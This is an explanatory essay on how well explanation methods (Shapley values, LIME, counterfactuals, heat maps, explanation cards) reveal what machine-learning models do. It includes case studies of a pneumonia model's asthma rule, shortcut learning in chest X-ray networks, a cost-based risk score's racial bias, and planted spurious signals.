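Two factors can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent, which is 10 points. If A comes after B, it raises the risk from 15 to 45 percent, which is 30 points, so A's average is 20. B adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 15. The two averages add up to the 35-point difference in risk between a patient with neither factor and a patient with both.

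Other models would give the same patient the same two numbers:

| Model | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | 10% | 20% | 15% | 45% | A 20, B 15 |
| Purely additive | 10% | 30% | 25% | 45% | A 20, B 15 |
| Overlapping factors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 45% | A 20, B 15 |

In the hospital's model, most of the added risk comes from having A and B together. In the additive model, each factor adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, and in the overlapping model, either factor alone adds most of the risk. A doctor who sees only the prediction and the two Shapley values can't tell which of these rules the hospital is using. If a treatment removed B, the predicted risk would fall to 20 percent under the hospital's model, 30 percent under the additive model and 40 percent under the overlapping model. The fall equals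 the Shapley value of 15 points only in the additive model.

The calculation is correct, but an average over two orders can't show how different the two amounts were. Some variants of SHAP report interactions separately, and a model with a pairwise term would show the interaction directly. On the percentage scale, the hospital's rule is 10 + 10A + 5B + 20AB, where the last term applies only to patients with both factors.

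The LIME weights of 30 and 25 also differ from the Shapley values of 20 and 15, although both describe the same prediction. Here a factor's LIME weight is how much the prediction would fall if that factor alone were removed. Its Shapley value averages this with the effect of adding the factor to a patient who has neither factor. Anyone who reads both as "importance" will think they conflict.

### Counterfactuals

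A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change v to a record x for which x + v gets a different decision. Suppose the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 30 percent or more. Under the hospital's own model, removing either factor removes the patient's flag. Under the additive model, only removing A does, and under the overlapping model, both factors must be removed. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish three models that Shapley values can't, although they don't show the predicted risks.

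Someone still has to choose which change to report. Rudin gives the example of a refused borrower who could qualify either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The useful change to report is the one that is easier for her, but the lender doesn't know which that is, and she may not know until she tries.

### Tracing features and circuits inside a network

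All these methods work by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. Researchers can also look inside a neural network. They record how strongly its units respond to many inputs and look for combinations of units, called features, that respond to something recognisable. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network to express the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. They then trace how earlier features influence later ones and the output. A chain of such influences is called a circuit.

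A trace is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening. If researchers think a lending network refuses people because of an internal "rents a home" feature, they can suppress the feature and see whether refusals turn into approvals. This is stronger evidence than asking a language model for its reasons, which only produces more text. But the second network never reproduces the original activity perfectly, and people label the features after looking at examples, so a feature labelled "rents a home" may also respond to applicants who have recently moved.

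### Must an explanation of an opaque model be wrong?

Rudin argues that a simple explanation of a model too complicated to read must differ from the model in some cases. If it matched in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and an institution could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the person relying on it can't tell which cases those are.

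The argument is sound for explanations that try to imitate the model, such as LIME's weighted sum, which was wrong for the patient with neither factor. It doesn't apply to the Shapley values or the counterfactuals, which were all correct. She objects that those leave too much out. She shows two heat maps of a photograph of a dog, made to show which parts of the image a network relied on for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same, and knowing which parts the network used doesn't explain how it used them.

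An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly but describe the wrong rule. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but do not use race directly. Because race is correlated with both in the data, an explanation that refers to race could match the model's predictions fairly well. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a weighted sum to the scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS appears not to be a weighted sum, so the race term may only have made up for the poor fit. Her objection shows that the fitted sum couldn't reveal how COMPAS produced the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are fair.

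Two of Rudin's other objections are practical. A judge who knows something that isn't in the record can't tell how far to adjust an opaque score. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. Complicated models also need a lot of data entry. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts, and if clerks get 1 percent of them wrong, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 percent for a rule list that needs only three facts.

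### Explanations as idealisations

Fleisher argues that methods like LIME can provide understanding, though he agrees that they work differently from the models they describe and sometimes give different answers. His reason is that much of science relies on descriptions that are false in the same way. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law come to understand something real about pressure and volume. Physicists often use the law even though they have a more accurate equation.

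He thinks the false parts of such a model help in three ways. They make the model simple enough to follow. They also show what doesn't matter. From a model that sets the attraction between molecules to zero, a physicist learns that this attraction can usually be ignored, just as LIME gives zero weight to an unimportant fact. Finally, they isolate one pattern among many. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-run benefit of sharing. LIME similarly leaves out large changes to a record, because a borrower can more easily act on small ones.

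This is a good answer to the claim that an inexact explanation can't teach anybody anything. But people who use such an explanation also need to know where it holds. Physicists know roughly at which pressures and temperatures the gas law stops working. The weighted sum −10 + 30A + 25B is useful, but it holds only for patients with at least one of the factors, and it is dangerous if the doctor doesn't know that. LIME can report that it found no acceptable fit, but a list of weights doesn't show how much the patient's facts can change before the fit becomes poor. Fleisher himself says that these explanations need the same kind of support as scientific models, and that many current ones may lack it. Different methods often disagree about which facts matter, and a dishonest developer can manipulate some of them. He also holds that an institution that gives somebody a reason for a refusal should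 give the real one.

### When does one explanation narrow down the model?

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much a person learns from a single explanation. They conjecture that if a model has useful local explanations for every case, the model must be simple. To make this precise, they start with all the models the person considers possible. Learning the prediction for one case x rules out every model that gives x a different prediction. Learning the explanation also rules out every model that would have a different explanation at x. The explanation is informative if the models that remain are, as a group, less flexible than those left after learning only the prediction.

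They measure flexibility with Rademacher complexity. Take n random cases, toss a coin for each, and write +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model in the group whose outputs best match the tosses:

R = average over cases and tosses of [ the largest value, over models f in the group, of (1/n)(s₁f(x₁) + … + sₙf(xₙ)) ]

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tosses. A group that can match any tosses could still do anything on other cases. If R is the same before and after an explanation, the explanation hasn't reduced that freedom.

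Their proofs show that the answer depends on what the person already knows about the model. The slope of the output at x measures how the prediction responds to tiny changes in each fact. If the person knows that the model is a weighted sum, the slope and one prediction determine the whole model. If the model could be any smooth function, the slope gives no information about other cases, because one can always bend a function very close to x to give it the required slope without changing it at any of the sampled cases. The slope becomes informative again if the person knows limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change.

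Counterfactuals behave similarly. A decision tree with at most three questions per case has at most eight end points. One of them must cover the refused applicant, and a counterfactual fixes the prediction at another, which leaves fewer free to match coin tosses. With no limit on the number of questions, the tree can always have another end point, so the counterfactual reveals nothing about other cases. SHAP is also informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample cases, and uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

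SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models, which have a readable form. In those models it recovers each fact's contribution exactly, apart from a constant. But if the curves relating each fact's value to its contribution can be arbitrarily jagged, knowing the contribution of age at 43 doesn't help a reader predict it at 44. For a single explanation to be informative, the curves also have to be reasonably smooth, or the reader has to see the whole of them.

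Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions, in their current form, are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer adds a guarantee about the model. Their results support requiring such guarantees, but "uninformative" here refers only to what an explanation lets someone infer about other cases. A borrower who learns that she would have got the loan with $10,000 more in her account has still learned something definite about her own application. The proofs also address the worst case, in which she knows almost nothing about the model, and they establish the conjecture only for particular methods and kinds of model. Even an informative explanation may not identify the model, however. In the hospital example, with only two yes-or-no factors, the Shapley values rule out a great many models but are consistent with all three in the table.

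### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever supplies an explanation should also supply the missing guarantee. Its example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and can't get a loan. The bank tells her that she would qualify with $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

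Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 won't hurt her and that being two years older won't change the answer. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. None of this follows from the counterfactual. The researchers give an example of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which moving further in the recommended direction leads to refusal again. A bank can check whether its model behaves this way, but an applicant can't.

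An explanation card gives the results of such a check in plain language. For a decision tree trained on German credit records, the sample card advises an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. It says the advice holds for any larger amount as long as he doesn't open a checking account. A change in his housing makes no difference, but a change in his job or number of dependants might. The researchers prove that a counterfactual becomes informative, in the 2025 paper's sense, once it comes with a region in which it remains valid.

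Their SHAP card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, yet the patient's predicted risk falls when only his age increases. This can happen because changing his age also changes the SHAP values of his other facts. The card therefore plots two lines, showing the largest and smallest changes in prediction as age varies for each of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. The doctor can read the SHAP values roughly as she would read the curve of an additive model only if these lines are close together.

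Fleisher's defence needs a statement of where the simplification holds, and cards would supply one. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people understand the cards. Recipients also have to trust the bank's calculations. The loan card is so clear partly because the model is a decision tree, so the bank can simply put the relevant part of the model's rule on the card. For a very irregular model, an accurate card might have to limit its advice to cases where almost nothing else changes.

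### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Simple models seem to allow the most dependable explanations, and Rudin says they are often not significantly less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants were to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the opaque models were no more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the learning algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

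In her best-known comparison, the Florida rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, so the courts needn't pay for a secret formula. The comparison doesn't show that readable models are as accurate as complicated learned ones, because by her own account experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and people could probably read it if it weren't a trade secret. For evidence of that, she cites other studies of reoffending, in which readable and standard machine-learning methods did about equally well.

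The 2026 results from Catalonia are a more direct test, because CatBoost is a strong modern method for data in tables. Its lead of 0.7 percentage points would mean about seven more correct predictions per thousand people, if half reoffended. A prison service could reasonably give up those seven for a score its officers can check, though a hospital might not if each one were a missed cancer. This is one dataset, and others may contain complicated patterns that a short score would miss.

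Rudin also argues that good readable models are likely to exist, because when many different models are almost equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. The 78 Catalan scoring models fit this idea. But the argument doesn't guarantee a simple model, and it depends on the good models being varied. Very accurate models can't differ much in their predictions, so the argument is more persuasive for outcomes that nobody predicts well, such as reoffending, than for those where the best models make few mistakes.

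The case for a trade-off between accuracy and readability is clearest for images and language. Fleisher notes that many developers see a large accuracy advantage for deep networks in visual recognition and translation, and he accepts that there seems to be a trade-off in those areas. Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks a network can be both deep and partly readable. Her group trained one to identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, with parts of training photographs. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the network is about as accurate as the ordinary one it was built from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but how it judges that two throats are alike still depends on layers that nobody can read.

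Rudin suggests that any organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The people choosing between the two kinds would then know the difference in accuracy on their own data.

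## How did a readable rule expose the fault in a pneumonia model?

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a Pittsburgh-based project wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Home treatment costs less, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) adds that it is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers had to choose between a neural network and models that people could read, and they rejected the network because of a rule about asthma found in a different model.

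*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main dataset, which covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia discharged from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 variables to describe each patient, including age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, and about 11 percent did. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Because the data came only from hospital patients, it included nobody treated at home.

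### Eight methods with similar error rates

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this decision, because sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tested a rule-learning program on these data, first with the two errors weighted equally and then with a missed death weighted 30 times as heavily as an unnecessary admission. With equal weights, the program classified about 90 percent of the test patients correctly, but it labeled nearly all of them low-risk, and almost 10 percent of those died. With the heavier weight on missed deaths, accuracy fell to 45 percent, but the low-risk group shrank to 35 percent of the patients and only 1 percent of that group died, about what the project's doctors required.

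Cooper and colleagues therefore used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, and counted how many of those had died. They compared eight methods, including the rule learner, a neural network with about 600 weights, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the facts into a probability. Whichever method they used to select about 30 percent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 percent of those selected had died. The eight error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other for every group size from 10 to 60 percent of the patients. A new study would have needed at least 27,000 patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any one of the other methods, and more than two million for some comparisons.

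Caruana, who worked on the original project, and his later colleagues describe a clearer advantage for the network. They measure it by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On the 14,199 patients, the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02, so giving it up meant only a small loss in performance. The loss was much larger on another of the project's datasets, where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

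### The rule about asthma

The rule learner's models in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, which a doctor could read one at a time. One of them predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned this rule from one of the project's datasets:

has asthma ⇒ lower risk of death

The rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death looked like a mistake, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to choose whom to send home would withhold the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

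The published evidence for this explanation is thin. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues list asthma among their variables but don't report the rule. Caruana and colleagues described it about twenty years later, without saying how many asthma patients had gone to intensive care. Later accounts are more definite. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) states that all the asthma patients received aggressive care. In Nautilus, the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein attributes the pattern to hospital policy, but a single hospital's policy could hardly explain a pattern in records from 78 hospitals. The pattern is better established, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in those records in 2015.

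### What the team could infer about the network

Nobody had found the asthma rule by examining the network. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the network had "certainly" done so too. This was a sensible guess because both had learned from the same patients and a network can easily represent such a simple pattern. Later work supports this kind of inference. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) found in *GAM Changer* that an additive model of the 14,199 patients predicts a sudden drop in risk after age 100. They report the same drop in a random forest and in XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees, though the drop is harder to spot in those models.

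Still, "certainly" was too strong, because models with similar accuracy can follow different rules. The team could have tested the guess by changing "asthma" from yes to no in patients' records and checking whether the network's predictions changed, much as D'Amour and colleagues later did with the times of blood tests. Neither the 1997 paper nor the 2015 one reports such a test.

A test like that wouldn't have persuaded the team to use the network. They thought they could fix the asthma problem, but they were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know about. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. Changing one entry at a time can confirm a suspected pattern, but someone has to suspect it first.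 The rules led the team to suspect the asthma pattern, but they couldn't reveal patterns that only the network had learned, and the network's higher accuracy suggested that there were some.

The team decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, as a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

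### Deaths in hospital and deaths at home

The learning algorithm had worked properly, and the correlation between asthma and survival was genuine. The problem was that the label recorded deaths under the treatment patients had actually received. Write D for death, x for the facts known when a patient arrives, and t for the treatment. A model trained on this label estimates

P(D | x) = sum over treatments t of [ P(t | x) × P(D | x, t) ]

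The first factor is how often doctors gave treatment t to patients like this one, and the second is how often such patients died after receiving it. But to decide whether to send a patient home, a doctor needs

P(D if sent home | x)

which is the share of such patients who would die if doctors sent all of them home. It doesn't depend on how doctors treated them in the past.

Some invented figures show how much the two quantities can differ. For simplicity, patients without asthma in this example have the same risk in hospital and at home.

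| Patients | Number | Past treatment | Deaths recorded | Deaths if all sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | Intensive care | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | Ordinary ward | 900 (10%) | 900 (10%) |

A model trained on these records would correctly estimate the recorded risks at 5 and 10 percent. If the hospital then sends home the 1,000 patients with the lowest predicted risk, it will choose the asthma patients, and 200 of them will die instead of 50. Sending home 1,000 of the other patients would have caused no extra deaths.

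Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the 5 percent figure more precise. Checking the model against the test set wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the asthma patients in it had also been in intensive care. A model that predicted their true risk at home, 20 percent, would score worse on the test than one that predicted 5 percent.

The rule looked wrong only because most asthma patients had received intensive care. Suppose that only 60 percent had, and that the rest had received care no better than at home. Their recorded death rate would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 percent. The model would then have learned that asthma slightly raises the risk, which would seem plausible to doctors. But it would still estimate the risk of sending these patients home at little more than half its true value.

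### What the 2015 model showed

Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data from the same 14,199 patients, with a term for each of the 46 variables and for ten pairs of them. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. They didn't retrain the neural network, but its earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the additive model. At least on this dataset, doctors could have had a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy.

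The model again gave asthma patients a lower risk, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that they have the same cause as the asthma pattern, since these patients may also get earlier care and more of it. They recommend investigating this before anyone uses the model.

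The model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea, a sign of kidney trouble, had not been measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91 percent of patients had a zero. Caruana and colleagues found this surprising, although the 1997 paper had explained it in a note under its list of variables.

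The curve for age was flat until 50, rose slowly until the mid-sixties and then climbed steeply until about 90. It had small jumps at 67 and 86, and it fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump by changing people's activity or health insurance. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, in which case the second jump would be another effect of past treatment, but one that raises the predicted risk. The fall after 100 may be due to chance, since very few patients were over 95, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The curve alone can't show whether any of these explanations is right.

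### Editing the model

An additive model sums its terms, so a person can change one without altering the others. Wang and colleagues built software that lets a user select part of a term's curve and level it, draw a straight line across it or force it to keep rising. The software shows how the change affects accuracy and which patients it affects, and it logs every edit.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician and several researchers edited the pneumonia model. They raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, which lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. They also smoothed the jump in risk at age 86 and set the effect of asthma to zero. The paper calls the asthma edit conservative, because asthma patients arguably should have a higher predicted risk than average.

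In the invented example, setting the asthma term to zero would leave it much too low. A term of −0.75 in log-odds lowers a patient's predicted risk from 10 to 5 percent. Setting it to zero restores the prediction to 10 percent, but the true risk at home is 20 percent, which requires a term of about +0.81. That number has to come from doctors' judgement or from data on patients treated at home, because the hospital records can't provide it. The software's accuracy figures can't confirm it either, because they depend on the same label, and the correct edit would make them worse.

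Editing also gives a lot of power to whoever does it. One of the seven data scientists interviewed for the paper worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns.

Caruana and colleagues mention deleting the asthma variable and retraining as one possible repair for the neural network, but they point out that this also changes the curves of any variables correlated with asthma. The pneumonia records include wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of illnesses that includes asthma.

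Suppose 800 of the 1,000 asthma patients in the example wheeze, but only 200 of the 9,000 others do. Of the 1,000 patients who wheeze, 40 with asthma and 20 without it died, a rate of 6 percent. The rate among everyone else is 9.9 percent. A model retrained without the asthma variable would therefore learn that wheezing lowers the risk, and its predictions would still favour sending most asthma patients home. The problem would also be harder to find, because a doctor checking the model for asthma would find no term for it. Keeping the variable during training and editing its term afterwards is safer, though the terms for related conditions may need editing too.

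### Could the team have found the fault without the rule?

The researchers could have predicted the problem by asking how doctors had treated the patients in the records, and they came close to doing so. In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues warned that using a model trained only on hospital patients means assuming that those with a low death rate would do as well at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and said the data should ideally include some people treated at home. Sending patients home at random would have given the best data, but they ruled that out as unethical. They suggested giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

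These warnings didn't include any specific condition for which the assumption might fail. A doctor could have identified such conditions before any training by listing those for which hospitals already give pneumonia patients especially intensive care, and asthma would presumably have been on the list. Because of the rule, the team noticed asthma without anyone having to think of it first.

Part of the remedy didn't require reading a model. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. It extended the label to cover severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. Under this label, an asthma patient who survived respiratory failure thanks to intensive care no longer counted as a good outcome. But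 doctors had chosen whom to send home, perhaps for reasons missing from the records, so the deaths among patients treated at home don't show what would have happened to the admitted patients if they had been sent home.

Reading the rule was useful only because the reader knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Someone who didn't know this could have taken the rule for an ordinary finding. Even specialists can pass over such a pattern. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) presents a readable model of deaths in intensive care in which patients with AIDS have a lower risk. Its appendix says most of the curves agree with medical knowledge and gives examples of details to investigate, including a higher risk among young patients and a dip in the curve for bilirubin, a substance the liver clears from the blood. The AIDS result is not among these examples. It may have a harmless explanation,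 but the curve can't show whether these patients were less ill than the others or received better care.

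## Which flaws do explanations find, and which do they miss?

The asthma rule came from a fault in the label, since deaths under intensive care differ from deaths at home. A second kind of fault, called a shortcut, lies in the inputs, where a model relies on something in the record that has no bearing on the condition it is meant to detect. A third kind lies in the population, where the people in the training or test data differ from those who will receive the predictions. For example, a factory closure can make one year's borrowers unrepresentative. A dataset can have more than one of these faults, and reading the model's rules helps much more with some than with others.

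### Networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The labels, taken from radiologists' reports, recorded pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images.

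A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the new Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the new NIH images alone. Because the network ranked patients better across the two hospitals than within either one, it was probably using the hospital each image came from as a clue.

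A model that used only that clue would reach an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. If we randomly pick one patient with pneumonia and one without from the pooled test images, in about 73 percent of such pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A model that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these pairs right. In about 25 percent of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and the model gets half of them right by guessing. Zech and colleagues tested this model after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and measured an AUC of 0.861.

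They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. To vary how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, they then drew five training groups, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

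| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored best on the ordinary test, and worst elsewhere, when the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia most strongly. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

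Explanations played a small part in this. The researchers made heat maps for the network that identified the hospital, and the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token wouldn't have solved the problem, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

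### What heat maps added in the COVID-19 studies

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what such networks learn. According to a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the team already suspected a problem because the published models were trained on COVID-positive images that all came from one source and negative images that all came from another. Any difference between the sources would then predict the disease perfectly.

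Their first dataset copied this design, with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second came from a single region of Spain, so they expected fewer differences between its positive and negative images. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset. The same drop occurred with simpler models and with a stricter definition of a positive case.

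By this point the team knew that something was wrong, and explanations helped them find out what. Heat maps of the COVID networks often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, image corners and the patient's shoulders. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images so that they looked positive, and vice versa. This network made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the borders of the image.

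A heat map alone would have left room for doubt, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. In one pair, swapping the markers between the negative and positive images multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's odds by about 280. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

They also argue that testing a network at another hospital isn't enough, because some shortcuts work everywhere. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that can recognise a patient's sex will do better on both. They trained networks to recognise sex and showed that this works on X-rays from new hospitals, but no heat map revealed it. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might pass a test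 at any hospital and still miss emergency patients who haven't been treated yet. A heat map could expose this fault by highlighting the tube, while a test at another hospital would not.

Heat maps are much less useful for faults that have no particular location, such as a shortcut based on the sharpness of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead uses models that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If one of these models can separate the COVID-positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the property it responds to is a shortcut in that dataset. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but none in three collections that medical professionals curated.

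Some medical networks still work well in a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six recent studies, most of which report small drops in performance. For example, the AUC of a commercial system for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems use a commercial risk score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

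The researchers checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, whatever their race. In symbols, with R for the score and Y for a measure of health, they asked whether

average Y among Black patients with score R = average Y among white patients with score R

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

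The cause was the label that the developers had trained the model to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care. They had assumed that sicker people cost more, but because access to care is unequal, less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients. In this sample, Black patients had on average 58 percent more active chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more.

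Reading the rules would probably not have exposed this. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, and a rule that raises the score for more hospital visits would seem sensible to any doctor and would be correct for predicting cost. Someone who knew that the label was cost might have guessed there was a problem, but to measure it the researchers needed patients' diagnoses and laboratory results, which the model's rules don't contain. *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The remedy also came from outside the rules. The researchers retrained the model with data on patients' health in place of insurance claims, which reduced the bias by 84 percent, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals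 is racially biased*.

### The wrong population

A fault can lie in the choice of patients, as it did with a recent model for 15 eye diseases. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on the developers' own test images, but the model classified only 64.7 percent of 68 patients correctly in a clinic. One reason for the gap was that photographs of the same patient were in both the training set and the test set, so the network could score well by recognizing patients from the training set. When the developers kept each patient's images together, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms fell from 0.931 to 0.623, although a changed mix of cases may explain part of the drop.

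Another reason was that 21 percent of the test images were normal, compared with 51 percent of the patients in the clinic. A network adjusted to the first group will report disease too often in the second. An explanation can't show this, because it describes the network, which is the same in both places. Somebody has to compare the test images with the clinic's patients to find the fault.

### Planting a fault on purpose

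In all these cases, researchers learned about the fault from evidence they happened to have, so the cases can't show how many faults explanations would miss. To find that out, researchers have to put faults into a model and see whether explanations reveal them.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network had learned this shortcut, they added the signal to images it had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the altered class. They called a network flawed if more than 85 percent switched and sound if fewer than 10 percent did.

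They then made heat maps with four methods and compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. A score of 1 means that the two are identical, and anything above 0.75 counts as highly similar. These are the scores for dog photographs that carry the tag:

| Method | Flawed network, which relies on the tag | Sound network, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
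| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

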